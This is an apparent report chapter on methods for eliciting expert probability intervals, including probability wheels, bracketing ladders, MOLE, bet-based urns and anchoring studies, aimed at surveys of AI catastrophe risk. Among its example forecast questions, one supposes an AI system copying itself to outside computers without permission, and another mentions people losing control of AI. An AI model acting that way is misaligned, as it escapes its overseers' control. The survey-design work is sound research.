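Both procedures come from decision analysis, a method for helping managers and officials choose under uncertainty. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes how a group at the Stanford Research Institute, later SRI International, questioned experts. The group's favourite tool was the probability wheel, a disk with an orange and a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer asks whether the event is more or less likely than the pointer landing on orange after a spin, then changes the size of the orange sector until the expert finds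 the two equally likely. The fraction of the disk that is then orange is the expert's probability for the event.

Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise interviewers to start with a wheel sector that is much too small, then show one that is much too large, before narrowing the range. The two easy choices make the expert comfortable with the task. Their manual includes a lightly disguised interview with a marketing man about a new machine. He had to choose between betting that yearly sales would exceed 1,000 units and betting that the wheel would land on orange. He chose sales when the wheel was 20% orange and the wheel when it was 80% orange. At 35% he still chose sales but found the decision much harder, and at 45% he had no preference.

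The interviewer wanted one probability and took the coin flip as the answer. To get a probability interval, the interviewer would look for two other points: the largest sector at which the man is still sure he prefers sales, and the smallest at which he is sure he prefers the wheel. The interval between them would include 35%, where he hesitated.

The wheel works only between about 10% and 90%, because people can't judge the size of very thin sectors. That rules it out for most of the range that matters for AI catastrophe. For rare events, Staël von Holstein and Matheson suggest a chart of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, on which one square stands for 1 in a million and 100 squares for 1 in 10,000. They also suggest poker hands, but they put the chance of a royal flush at roughly 1 in 65,000, when it is 1 in 649,740 for five cards from a full pack. Interviewers should check every comparison before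 using it, since even specialists can get a small probability wrong by a factor of ten.

In their experience, though, splitting a rare event into a chain of more likely ones generally works better than asking about it directly. An expert might give separate bounds for AI becoming capable of causing a catastrophe this century, for people losing control of such an AI if it exists, and for mass deaths if they lose control. Suppose her bounds are 10% and 40% for the first step, and 15% and 50% for each of the others. Multiplying the lower bounds gives about 0.2%, and multiplying the upper bounds gives 10%. The wheel can show every number in this chain. But the chain leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways, such as deliberate misuse, so the interviewer has to add those separately.

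### Working inwards and working outwards

The two-sided ladder works inwards from values that are surely wrong. An interviewer could instead ask for a best guess and work outwards: "You said 1 in 50. Is 1 in 100 surely too low? Is 1 in 300?" An expert with perfectly stable beliefs would reach the same bounds either way.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people stop adjusting too soon. If an expert always stops one rung early, for example, the two directions should produce opposite errors.

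| Procedure | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 1 in 300 | 1 in 10 | 1.5 |
| Inwards, one rung early | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4 | 2.5 |
| Outwards, one rung early | 1 in 100 | 1 in 30 | 0.5 |

Her interval comes out too wide when she works inwards, because she starts to have doubts at 1 in 300 when she should still be sure, and too narrow when she works outwards, because she stops too soon. An error of one rung at each end is enough to make the first interval five times as wide as the second.

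Selective recall leads to the same prediction. The ends of the ladder bring to mind reasons for extreme values, while a best guess mostly brings to mind reasons that support it.

The interview about the new machine shows both errors in one person. The interviewer first asked for an extreme value, and the man gave a 1 in 10 chance that sales would exceed 3,000 units. Later, using the wheel, he put the chance at less than 1 in 20. The interviewer told him that such early answers often overstate the chance of extreme outcomes. When another set of questions started from the middle of his range, his answers put half of his probability between 1,000 and 1,400 units, a noticeably narrower spread than he gave with the wheel. This is one simulated conversation, based closely on a real one, but Staël von Holstein and Matheson say that ranges built up from the middle are generally too narrow.

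The prediction could still fail, because an expert who has said "surely too low" four times in a row may say it a fifth time out of habit, which would make an inward interval too narrow. Recent experiments have also cast doubt on insufficient adjustment, as the first section explained. Where possible, a researcher should give some experts the inward procedure and others the outward one. If the two groups' intervals are about equally wide, early stopping is probably not a serious problem.

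Many interviewers now prefer to begin with the extremes. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, a package of instructions and software for people who question experts. In SHELF, the expert names plausible limits, between which the unknown quantity almost certainly lies, before making finer judgments. Alhussain and Oakley (2017), in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, begin the same way. They suggest, but don't test, that an expert who has two limits in front of her can't anchor on both at once, so each may influence her less. Cruickshank (2018), in *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, also had interviewers ask students for the upper and lower limits first, so that the students would not settle on a middle value and adjust from there.

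SHELF's plausible limits, which apply to a quantity, correspond more closely to the two ends of the ladder than to bounds on a probability. An interviewer could borrow the idea and let the expert choose those ends, for example by saying, "Name a probability so small that you would surely rule it out." The researcher would then no longer supply the first number. But each expert would start from a different place, and people can anchor on numbers they produce themselves, as the students with the long multiplication did. Fixed ends are better for a survey that compares experts.

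### Two ways of asking about a date

With a date, the interviewer can fix the year and ask for the probability, or fix the probability and ask for the year:

- "What is the chance that this happens before 2045?"
- "Before which year is there a 50% chance that this happens?"

Bracketing works whether the interviewer fixes the year or the probability. An interviewer who fixes the year varies the probability on a ladder, by halving or with the wheel. An interviewer who fixes the probability leaves the wheel at, say, 10% orange and varies the year: "Is it more likely that this happens before 2040 or that the pointer lands on orange, or can you not say?" Staël von Holstein and Matheson generally prefer to fix the value, here the year, because the expert then has to think about only one event at a time.

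The milestone from the previous section was driverless cars covering more than half of all car miles in the United States. The interviewer asks the expert about this milestone for three different years, in no particular order so that she doesn't just continue a pattern, and uses the wheel to find the point where she is indifferent.

| Order asked | Year | Chance that it happens before this year |
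|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2035 | 10% |
| 1st | 2045 | 40% |
| 3rd | 2060 | 70% |

These are three points on a curve that shows how the probability builds up over time. The curve has to rise or stay level, and it does. It gains 30 percentage points between 2045 and 2060, or two points a year, so a straight line between those two points reaches 50% in 2050. The low end of her 80% interval is 2035. The high end is the year before which she sees a 90% chance, which can't be found from these three points. The interviewer has to ask about a later year and, as in the model question, allow the answer "no such year".

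The interviewer can then use the other format as a check: "Which is more likely, that this happens before 2050, or that it happens later or never?" If the curve matches her beliefs, the expert should find it hard to choose. If she picks "before 2050" without hesitation, the interviewer shows her the conflict and asks which answer she would like to change. The interviewer should also ask about the curve's shape. It rises by three percentage points a year up to 2045 and by two afterwards, so the expert should agree that the milestone is more likely to arrive in 2040 than in 2055. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise interviewers to number the plotted points in the order of the answers and to hide the plot until the end, because people who see it tend to give answers that fit a smooth curve.

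An expert who can't settle on 40% for 2045 can give bounds instead, perhaps 30% and 50%. Doing this for each year turns the curve into a band.

An interviewer can also fix the probabilities without a wheel. The expert looks for a year that makes "earlier" and "later or never" equally likely, which is the middle of her distribution. She then splits each side into two equally likely parts. Decision analysts often call this bisection, and the UK government's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* lists it among four techniques for questioning a single expert. It differs from halving as described above, in which the computer or interviewer calculates each midpoint and the expert only judges it. Staël von Holstein and Matheson use bisection mainly as a check, because it starts from the middle and works outwards. They also warn against continuing it far into the tails. Ten successive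 splits of the earliest part would lead to a chance of about 1 in 1,000, but each answer depends on the ones before it, so small errors accumulate.

Experiments disagree about which format is better. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, which used a probability wheel, found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the value and asking for its probability. The answers were more accurate and more often in a possible order, and most participants preferred this method. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, found the reverse when 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the rouble's exchange rate. People either divided 100% among five ranges of values or gave the values for five fixed percentages. A person's accuracy in the first survey predicted their accuracy in the fifth much better when the percentages were fixed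 (a correlation of 0.58, against 0.26).

These results are less contradictory than they seem. Zhu and colleagues asked which format better identifies good forecasters, and a format can do that well without making the average forecast more accurate. They also scored the two formats by different rules, and their simulations showed that scores for the fixed-value format bunch together when events turn out as expected, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. When the percentages were fixed, some participants also gave values in an impossible order, such as a higher value at 25% than at 50%. A computer form can and should catch this mistake immediately.

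Neither experiment covered dates decades away, and AI surveys have produced quite different timelines from the two formats, as a later section shows. It is safest to ask some experts in one format and some in the other.

A researcher who uses fixed probabilities must also decide which ones to use. Alhussain and Oakley note that people's estimates tend to become less reliable towards the extremes, which is a reason to ask for the one-third and two-thirds points. But they chose 5% and 95% because, in their experience, experts find moderate points harder to judge. The 10% and 90% points in the model question are a compromise.

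The starting-point problem also arises whenever the interviewer varies the year. If the range runs from 1 to 100 years after 2026, the ordinary midpoint is about 2076, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2036. An expert on AI timelines would probably find 2036 the more natural starting point, but starting there also suggests that the researchers expect the milestone soon.

### Choosing rungs, stopping and keeping records

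The rungs on the ladder above are about half a unit of base-10 log-odds apart, so for small probabilities each is roughly three times the one before. Even spacing matters because closely spaced rungs suggest where the researcher expects the answer to be. A ladder with ten rungs between 10% and 50% and only two below 1% would make a very low answer look unusual. Finer steps also add questions, and they help only if the expert can tell neighbouring rungs apart. A researcher can test this by asking a few people for their bounds twice, some days apart. If the answers usually shift by a rung, finer rungs would only add noise.

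One good reason to add a rung is that a decision would change near that value. In the interview about the new machine, the company would break even at 500 units, so the interviewer went back for another answer near that figure. Similarly, if a government would act on a risk above 1% but not below it, the researcher might add rungs at 1 in 200 and 1 in 50. Every expert should then see the same rungs, because different ladders may cause differences between their bounds.

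The first and last rungs should lie beyond what almost anyone believes. When many experts stop at the first rung, the ladder is too short, and the researcher can report only "1 in 10,000 or lower" for them.

A ladder pass ends when the expert is no longer sure. One further rung is worth showing, because a single "not sure" may be a slip. If she is sure again at that rung, the interviewer should go back and ask about both rungs. Halving ends when the remaining range has narrowed to the chosen gap. With the starting range and gap used here, that takes at most seven questions after the two end checks.

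Tiredness also limits how long a survey can be. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) warn in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* that a long series of choices between bets can exhaust an expert. Cruickshank's face-to-face interviews took an hour and a half on average for 20 questions, even though they were about topics such as library lifts and film earnings. A survey on AI risk with three events and two kinds of bounds already needs six sets of questions, each with up to 13 rungs, so most surveys will have room for only a few events.

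The two bounds alone are not enough of a record. For each expert, the researcher should keep:

- the exact wording of the event and the questions;
- the range, the scale, the rungs and the first value shown;
- which side came first, and every answer in order, including each "I cannot say";
- any answer the expert changed, with both versions and her reason;
- whether a bound lies at the end of the ladder;
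- her reasons for the two bounds.

Recording the order of the answers can help in interpreting them later. The marketing man first gave sales above 3,000 units a chance of 1 in 10, then lowered it to less than 1 in 20. The interviewer could recognise the first figure as an early answer about an extreme only because he had numbered the points. In a survey on AI risk, a record of the order would let a reader see that an expert who ruled out 1 in 4 had first been shown 99 in 100.

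## Computer-run procedures: random pairs and choices between bets

In the ladder and halving methods, the expert judges one value at a time. Two research groups have written programs that instead ask her to choose between two options. In the first program, she sees two numbers and picks the one she thinks is closer to the true value. In the second, she picks one of two bets and can win real money on it.

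### More-Or-Less Elicitation

Oil and gas companies rely on estimates of quantities that nobody can measure yet, and several of them supported research at the University of Adelaide on improving those estimates. Welsh and Begg (2018) describe the resulting computer program in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*.

1. The researcher sets a starting range wide enough to hold every reasonable answer.
2. The program draws two values at random from this range and asks which is closer to the true value.
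3. The expert picks one and marks her confidence on a slider from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain).
4. If she is certain, the program removes everything beyond the midpoint. For example, if she picks 100 over 200, every value above 150 goes. At any lower confidence the range stays as it is.
5. The program draws a new pair from what is left. After ten pairs, the remaining values are her range.

Like the two-sided ladder, MOLE narrows the range from the outside in, and a value stays in it unless the expert is certain enough to remove it. The researcher also doesn't choose a first value. Two experts will rarely see the same first pair, so any anchoring on that pair will differ between experts.

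The program also calculates a best guess from the answers the expert gives with less than full confidence. If she sees 100 and 200 and picks 200 with 70% confidence, the program puts her guess 70% of the way from 100 to 200, at 170. If she picks 100 with the same confidence, the guess is 130. The program then averages the guesses, leaving out those from pairs that lie outside the final range.

This rule is simple but hard to justify. Someone who is 70% sure that a quantity is closer to 200 than to 100 thinks there is a 70% chance that it is above 150. Her best guess could be 160 or 400, but the rule records 170. The rule also misrepresents the guesses of cautious people. If a woman thinks the answer is about 30 but says she is only 95% sure that it is closer to 200 than to 300, because she never claims to be certain, the program records a guess of 205.

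An earlier version, described in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh, Lee and Begg, 2008), made better use of such answers. If a person is 75% sure that 105 is closer to the true value than 130 is, it adds a weight of 0.75 to every value below the midpoint, 117.5, and 0.25 to every value above it. After ten pairs, the summed weights form a rough probability curve. The same idea works for questions about dates. An expert who is 70% sure that a milestone will come closer to 2060 than to 2040 has given a 70% chance that it comes after 2050, provided the question counts "never" as closer to 2060.

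MOLE's final range is meant to be certain to contain the true value, whereas the model question about driverless cars asked for an 80% interval. Welsh and Begg suggest converting the range to an interval by fitting a triangular distribution, whose density rises in a straight line from the lower end to the best guess, then falls in a straight line to the upper end. With ends at 2030 and 2090 and a best guess of 2045, the 80% interval runs from about 2039 to 2074. But the triangular shape is the researcher's assumption about the expert's beliefs, and it gives no probability to the event never happening.

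### Better ranges, or only wider ones?

Welsh and Begg compared MOLE with methods in which people directly state a minimum and a maximum. The percentages show how often the ranges contained the true value. A perfect score would be 100%, since the ranges from every method were supposed to be certain to contain it.

| Task | People analysed | Direct methods | MOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting circles | 31 | 22% to 27% | 85% |
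| Counting circles, with repeated direct estimates | 36 | 69% and 89% | 91% |
| General knowledge | 60 | 37% and 39% | 72% |
| Forecasts 7 and 28 days ahead | 158 | about 75% | about 93% |

In the first experiment, students saw a screen with a random number of circles between 100 and 300. MOLE started from a range of 0 to 400, and its final ranges averaged 264 circles wide. Ranges from the three direct methods averaged 72 to 84 circles wide, which was too narrow, a common problem discussed in a later section.

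But a program that asked no questions and cut 68 from each end of the starting range would produce a range of 68 to 332. That is exactly as wide as the average MOLE range, and it would have contained the true number every time. So the 85% can't show that the students' answers put the ranges in the right place.

The best guesses are better evidence that the answers mattered. MOLE's guesses rose and fell with the true number of circles (a correlation of 0.64), while the direct estimates showed no relation to it. That is surprisingly poor, since the students could see the circles, and Welsh and Begg wonder whether they found the task too hard or didn't try. In the second experiment, people who gave direct estimates of the same display ten times did much better, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49, compared with 0.66 for MOLE. With 36 people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

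The second experiment also suggests that some of the gain comes from combining repeated judgments. People saw the same circles in ten displays, mixed in with thirty others so that they would judge them afresh each time. Taking the lowest minimum and the highest maximum of the ten gave ranges almost as good as MOLE's, but took 17 minutes compared with three for MOLE.

Welsh and Begg tried to test the influence of the starting range directly in the general-knowledge experiment. For questions with percentages as answers, MOLE started with a range of 0 to 100. For others, the range ran from zero to either two or five times the true answer. If MOLE's advantage came from a narrow starting range, it should have been larger at two times the true answer than at five, but it was smaller. However, the two sets contained different questions, and the second set seems to have been harder, so Welsh and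 Begg call the test inconclusive. This way of setting the range couldn't be used for a real forecast, because it requires knowing the answer.

The percentage questions are the most similar to a question about risk, since everyone already knows the limits of the scale. On these questions, MOLE had little advantage in reducing overconfidence. Its users' confidence in their ranges exceeded their success rate by about 20 percentage points, compared with 18 and 25 for the two direct methods. MOLE users' ranges contained the true value more often, but their confidence was also higher.

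*Reducing overconfidence in forecasting with repeated judgement elicitation* (Welsh and Begg, 2015) reports the forecasting experiment, in which 158 oil-industry employees in the United States and Britain forecast gold and oil prices, share prices, temperatures and rainfall. Their direct ranges missed the true value about 25% of the time and their MOLE ranges about 7% of the time. The researchers had set the starting ranges from past data or current prices, for example within 5% of that day's gold price for the Americans' one-week forecast. They didn't compare the widths of the final ranges, because the starting ranges varied between questions and days. An employee who was never certain would have ended up with the researchers' starting range, so some of the MOLE ranges may have contained the true value because the researchers chose good starting ranges.

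The silver price question had the opposite problem, a starting range that was too narrow. The price moved more than the researchers had expected, so some of the Americans could not have included the true value in their final ranges, whatever they answered. Welsh and Begg dropped the question from the American results and widened the range for the British group. MOLE can only remove values from the starting range, so a range for AI risk has to be wide enough for both the most sceptical and the most worried experts.

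### Does MOLE prevent anchoring?

In the football experiment mentioned earlier, Clausen and Welsh had the same 62 people forecast some scores directly and others through ten MOLE pairs. The correlation with the arbitrary score was 0.27 for the direct forecasts and 0.02 for MOLE's best guesses.

The difference is clear, but the best-guess rule may explain part of it. Someone who answered "guessing" every time would get a best guess near 150, the middle of the starting range, whatever she believed and whatever number she had seen. Her guesses would show no anchoring, but they would also contain no information. MOLE's guesses missed the real scores by 46 points on average, compared with 40 for the direct guesses, which Clausen and Welsh attribute to the wide range of possible answers. MOLE's guesses did follow the differences between games slightly better. The program seems to have removed the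 visible anchor but introduced a weaker, hidden one in the middle of the range.

Welsh and Begg also looked for anchoring on the first pair that MOLE itself showed, and found no clear sign of it in the circle experiment. Each student gave only ten estimates, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

### Adapting MOLE to small risks

For the risk of an AI catastrophe, the program should ask which value is closer to the probabilities the expert could accept as her own, rather than which is closer to the truth. It should also remove the slider, because she would have to use it to say how sure she is of a probability. Three answers are enough: "surely the first", "surely the second" and "I cannot say". The program then finds bounds under the reasonable reading, without a best guess.

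The scale is a bigger problem, because "closer" depends on it. If the expert is sure that 0.1% is closer than 10%, the program removes everything above about 5% if it measures distance in percentage points, but everything above about 1% if it measures distance in log-odds.

An expert who believes the risk is exactly 2% and thinks in percentages will answer "surely 0.1%" when asked whether the risk is closer to 0.1% or 10%, because 2% is 1.9 points from 0.1% and 8 points from 10%. If the program works in log-odds, where 2% is closer to 10%, it then rules out the 2% she believes. The question must therefore state the scale, but few experts will want to calculate log-odds in their heads.

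The program could avoid this problem by showing the midpoint and asking, "Is your probability surely below 1%?" That is the same question without the need to judge distances, but it turns MOLE into ordinary bracketing with random values. Alternatively, the program could cut at the rejected value instead of the midpoint, as Clausen and Welsh did to reduce the effect of mistakes. An expert who is sure that 0.1% is closer than 10% must have a probability below 10% on either scale, so this cut is always safe. But it removes less of the range, so the expert has to compare more pairs.

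The scale also affects which values the program is likely to draw. If it draws evenly from 0% to 100%, only 2% of first pairs include a value below 1%. Drawing evenly in log-odds from 0.0001% to 99% puts half of all first values below 1%.

Here is how five pairs might go on the log-odds scale for the expert from the earlier examples, who finds 1 in 200 too low and 1 in 10 too high. The program splits the range at its midpoint and shows her that probability.

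| Pair | Midpoint | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% and 9% | 0.1% | Surely 9% | 0.1% to 99% |
| 1% and 90% | 23% | Surely 1% | 0.1% to 23% |
| 0.3% and 9% | 1.7% | I cannot say | 0.1% to 23% |
| 0.2% and 1% | 0.45% | Surely 1% | 0.45% to 23% |
| 1% and 8% | 2.9% | I cannot say | 0.45% to 23% |

Her lower bound is close to the one from the ladder, but her upper bound is more than twice as high because no random pair tested the values between 10% and 23%. Different pairs would have given different bounds. Halving avoids this because each question tests a value in the gap that is still open. Welsh and Begg suggest that a more sophisticated program could choose its pairs for efficiency and occasionally include a value already ruled out, to check that the expert meant to rule it out. For AI risk, a sensible compromise is to start with a few random pairs and finish with halving.

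### Paying for honest ranges

Neither MOLE nor the ladder penalizes careless answers. Economists often prefer to pay people in a way that rewards honesty. For a single probability, a scoring rule does this by basing the payment on the forecast and the outcome, so that a forecaster can expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what she believes.

No fixed rule of this kind works in general for probability intervals. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) attribute this to the expert's indecision. Suppose an expert's range is 0.5% to 10% and the rule penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Reporting 2% is better than reporting 8% if the probability is 0.5%, but worse if it is 10%. Her range includes both probabilities, so she can't say which report would score better. She has the same problem when comparing two intervals.

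Singh and colleagues propose that the user of a forecast should first explain how they turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging or by preparing for the worst case. The forecaster can then apply the same method to her own range and see which report she prefers. The user reveals only how likely each method is, because a forecaster who knew the exact method might tailor her report to it. Roughly, when her payment may depend on either end of the range, she does best to report both ends honestly.

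Another approach uses choices between bets instead of scoring rules, much like the probability wheel but with real money and an urn. A person's matching probability is the share of red balls at which she is indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red. One way to pay her is to have her choose between these two bets for each urn on a list, then pick one line at random and play the bet she chose there. Healy (2020) recommends presenting the payment as such a list in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, because descriptions that resemble an auction confuse people.

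### Why matching bets cannot separate belief from caution

*Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) illustrates the problem with a bag of 100 yellow and green chips. Someone has drawn four chips, putting each one back, and one was green. A woman bets on the colour of the next chip, and her matching probability is 0.66 for yellow and 0.26 for green.

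The two numbers add up to 0.92. She is avoiding bets with unknown odds, as most people do in Ellsberg's problem with the marbles. A common model of this behaviour says that her matching probability is a weighted average of her two bounds:

match = α × lower bound + (1 − α) × upper bound

The weight α (alpha) expresses her attitude to ambiguity, meaning how much she likes or dislikes unknown odds. At α = 1 she bets as if the worst case were true. But quite different people produce the same matches.

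| | Wide range, mild caution | Narrow range, strong caution |
|---|---|---|
| Range for yellow | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Range for green | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| α | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Match for yellow | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 | 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.66 |
| Match for green | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26 | 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.26 |

The two matches add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is (2α − 1) times the width of the range. Here it is 0.08 in both columns, from 0.2 × 0.4 in one and 0.8 × 0.1 in the other. A researcher can infer only the product from the bets, so they can't tell whether an AI expert who refuses bets on both sides of a question knows little or hates unknown odds.

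### Urns with unknown balls

Abdellaoui and colleagues solve this with urns whose contents are partly unknown. For example, 50 of an urn's 100 balls might be red and 10 blue, with the other 40 red or blue in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is then between 0.5 and 0.9.

The researcher looks for an urn that makes the woman indifferent both between betting on yellow and betting on red, and between betting on green and betting on blue. If her range for yellow is 0.5 to 0.9, an urn with the same range for red meets both conditions. Her caution lowers the value of the urn bets and the bag bets equally, so the urn's range matches hers however cautious she is. The calculation fails only at α = 0.5, when a person considers only the middle of the range and would treat "0.5 to 0.9" like an exact 0.7.

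The argument assumes that she feels the same about unknown balls as about unknown chips. Abdellaoui and colleagues defend this as no odder than assuming that money is worth the same to her in every bet. The assumption is less obvious for experts, because someone who has studied AI for twenty years may enjoy betting on it but dislike betting on an urn that a stranger has filled, which would make her range wrong.

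To find the right urn, the program searches for the minimum share of red and the minimum share of blue at the same time, using a two-dimensional form of halving. For each urn it asks for both choices, which can form four possible patterns. In the table, the assumed range for yellow is 50% to 90%, and α = 0.8.

| Urn's range for red | Yellow or red? | Green or blue? | What the program concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
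| 60% to 80% | Red | Blue | The urn's range lies inside hers |
| 40% to 95% | Yellow | Green | The urn's range contains hers |
| 60% to 95% | Red | Green | The urn's range is too high |
| 30% to 70% | Yellow | Blue | The urn's range is too low |

The first two rows narrow both bounds together. Her lower bound must be between 40% and 60%, and her upper bound between 80% and 95%, so the program picks its next urn within those limits. Either of the other two patterns determines the direction of the program's search. The program stops once it has found the range to within 0.15, or after 12 urns.

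She then sees the result on a slider with two cursors, one for the red minimum and one for the blue. She can move each cursor in steps of one percentage point to see what she would choose for each urn and correct the result. Only these confirmed choices count for payment, and a random draw decides which one she plays. If she reports a false range, she may have to play a bet she likes less.

### What 233 students did

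Abdellaoui and colleagues tried the method in three experiments in France. Sessions lasted about an hour, and each student received €10 plus €20 for a winning bet. Another 31 people failed a comprehension test and did not continue, which suggests the task is demanding.

In the first experiment, 101 students bet on bags of chips after learning the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. Their ranges narrowed as the evidence grew. When half of the earlier draws had been green, the median width was 0.64 after 4 draws and 0.10 after 100. In 80% of cases, the students' ranges contained the probability that a standard statistical calculation gives for the next chip.

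The other two experiments used events outside the laboratory. Eighty students bet on winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney, and 52 bet on marks in an entrance exam they had taken. Almost everyone gave ranges instead of exact probabilities. The ranges were wider for the less predictable of two exams. They were also wider for Sydney than for Paris, but that difference could be chance.

Some students' bounds on temperature implied that a day below 5°C was less likely than a day below 2°C, which is impossible. Such mistakes were rare in the exam experiment, where the program showed each student all their ranges on one screen and let them make changes. An AI survey that asks about the same event by 2030, 2050 and 2100 could easily use the same kind of screen.

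The comparison with ranges that students simply stated is the most useful result for anyone planning a survey. In the first experiment, every student bet on three bags and, without being paid for it, stated a range for the other three. The table gives the median widths.

| Earlier draws | Share green | From bets | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Half | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 | Half | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | Half | 0.10 | 0.50 |
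| 4 | A quarter | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | A quarter | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | A quarter | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated ranges are a fair approximation overall, but too wide when there is plenty of evidence. The last column supports a harsher conclusion, because the median stated width was 0.50 for five of the six bags, as if many students had chosen half the scale whatever they knew. Stated and chosen ranges agree for the bags with few draws, but that may be because the chosen ranges there also happened to be about 0.50 wide. Students who stated wider ranges tended to reveal wider ones through their bets, but the correlation was only 0.23. An expert's stated width may therefore depend more on her style of answering than on how much she knows.

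### Limits for AI risk

A precision of 0.15 is too coarse for small probabilities, because the example expert's whole range, from 0.5% to 10%, is narrower than that. The slider moves in steps of one percentage point, so it can't show 0.5%. A computer could replace the urn with a draw from 100,000 numbered tickets, of which at least 500 are red and at least 90,000 are blue. These minimums match her range exactly, and the computer could do the halving in log-odds. It is unclear whether people can choose sensibly between such lotteries.

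A finer urn doesn't solve the problem of payment. Nobody can collect a bet on human extinction, so a selfish expert should always bet against it, whatever she believes. After a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, there would be winners, but they might not be able to collect their money or buy much with it. Few experts will care about €20 paid in 2101. Researchers can still ask experts to make imaginary choices, as decision analysts often do, but then the experts lose the financial incentive to answer truthfully, which is the reason for using bets.

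They could instead pay for answers to related questions that somebody can settle within a year or so, for example:

- Before the end of 2027, will an AI company confirm that one of its systems copied itself to outside computers without permission?
- Before the end of 2027, will a government order a company to stop training an AI model?
- Before the end of 2027, will an official investigation conclude that a decision by an AI system caused at least ten deaths in a single incident?
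- When this panel answers the catastrophe question again next year, will its median upper bound be above 10%?

The last question is about the panel, whose members could influence the result, so the stakes should be small. Each expert would state a range for some questions and bet on the others, as the students did. If the experts' ranges are about as wide for well-documented events as for obscure ones, readers should not take the width of their catastrophe ranges as a measure of how little they know. Good results would be less conclusive, because someone can be honest and careful about next year without any insight into 2100. The questions should include some events that most experts consider very unlikely, since a method that works for probabilities of 40% may fail for probabilities of 0.5%.

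## How far the starting point moves the answer

In bracketing, the starting number comes from the person asking the questions, not from a wheel of fortune as in the classic anchoring experiment. Researchers have measured how the starting number affects answers about rents, household spending, prices and faint lights, and in most of these experiments a higher number led to higher answers.

### A starting point chosen by the analyst

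Decision analysts use midvalue splitting, a close relative of halving, to find out how much people value different amounts of something. Suppose a tenant's rent could be anywhere from €700 to €1,500 a month. She has to find a rent in between, so that a drop from €1,500 to that rent is worth as much to her as a further drop from there to €700. The analyst suggests a rent, asks which drop she values more, and suggests other rents until she can't choose.

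Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, tested this procedure at Delft University of Technology. They recruited 440 people online and analysed the answers of 320, excluding 84 who failed the task, for example by naming a rent outside the range, and 36 who did not finish.

Participants in four groups compared two suggested rents and then named the midvalue themselves. The low-start group saw €860 and then €1,020, while the high-start group saw €1,340 and then €1,180. Two counter-anchoring groups saw €860 and €1,340, in opposite orders. A fifth group named the midvalue without seeing any suggestions. All groups did the same for commuting distances between 5 and 20 kilometres. The table gives the average midvalue as a fraction of the range, where 0 is the lowest rent or distance and 1 is the highest.

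| Suggestions | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.45 |

On the full range of rents, the gap between the low and high groups is about €56. The gap is 0.59 standard deviations for rent and 0.42 for commuting, somewhat less than the average of about 0.8 for anchoring experiments. The anchoring index, which is the shift in answers divided by the distance between the starting points, is 0.07/0.6 for rent, or about 0.12.

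Even this modest shift affected the results of the decision analysis. Before the task, participants had adjusted a flat until they liked it as much as two others. When Sun and colleagues calculated the flats' values from the later answers, the adjusted flat's value was higher than the other two for 82% of the high-start group and 51% of the low-start group.

Sun and colleagues conclude that counter-anchoring and avoiding anchors are both effective. No midvalue is objectively correct, so the best benchmark is the group that received no suggestions. Compared with that group, the low start moved the average by only 0.01, while the high start moved it by 0.06 for rent and 0.04 for commuting. The low group's second suggestion happened to be close to what people said unprompted, so a researcher who had tried only low starts would have thought the procedure safe. Showing both values, in either order,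 kept the averages within 0.03 of the benchmark. The evidence is weaker for commuting, where the differences among the five groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

The two-sided ladder also shows values from both ends, but counter-anchoring may not help in the same way. Participants in the Delft study named one midvalue after seeing both suggestions, so the two pulls could cancel out. On the ladder, the expert sees low values just before she settles her lower bound and high values just before she settles her upper bound, so the two pulls could move the bounds apart.

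### Household surveys

Many people can't or won't tell an interviewer how much they spend or own, so economists use "unfolding brackets", which work much like halving. The interviewer asks whether the amount is at least $1,000, for example, and then asks about a higher or lower amount. In a survey of Americans aged 70 and over and their spouses, 64% gave a usable figure when asked an open question about their household's monthly spending. When interviewers went straight to brackets, 98% answered the first question.

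*Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly* (Hurd, McFadden and colleagues, 1998) randomly varied the first amount for 4,855 people in this survey. People could reach the same brackets from any first amount, so it should have made no difference. The table shows the results for people who went straight to brackets. The medians are from that paper, and the shares are from *A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data* (van Soest and Hurd, 2004), which reanalysed the data.

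| First amount | Median monthly spending | Under $1,000 | $5,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $895 | 57% | 1.1% |
| $1,000 | $1,146 | 42% | 1.2% |
| $2,000 | $1,415 | 31% | 2.6% |
| $5,000 | $1,455 | 32% | 5.9% |

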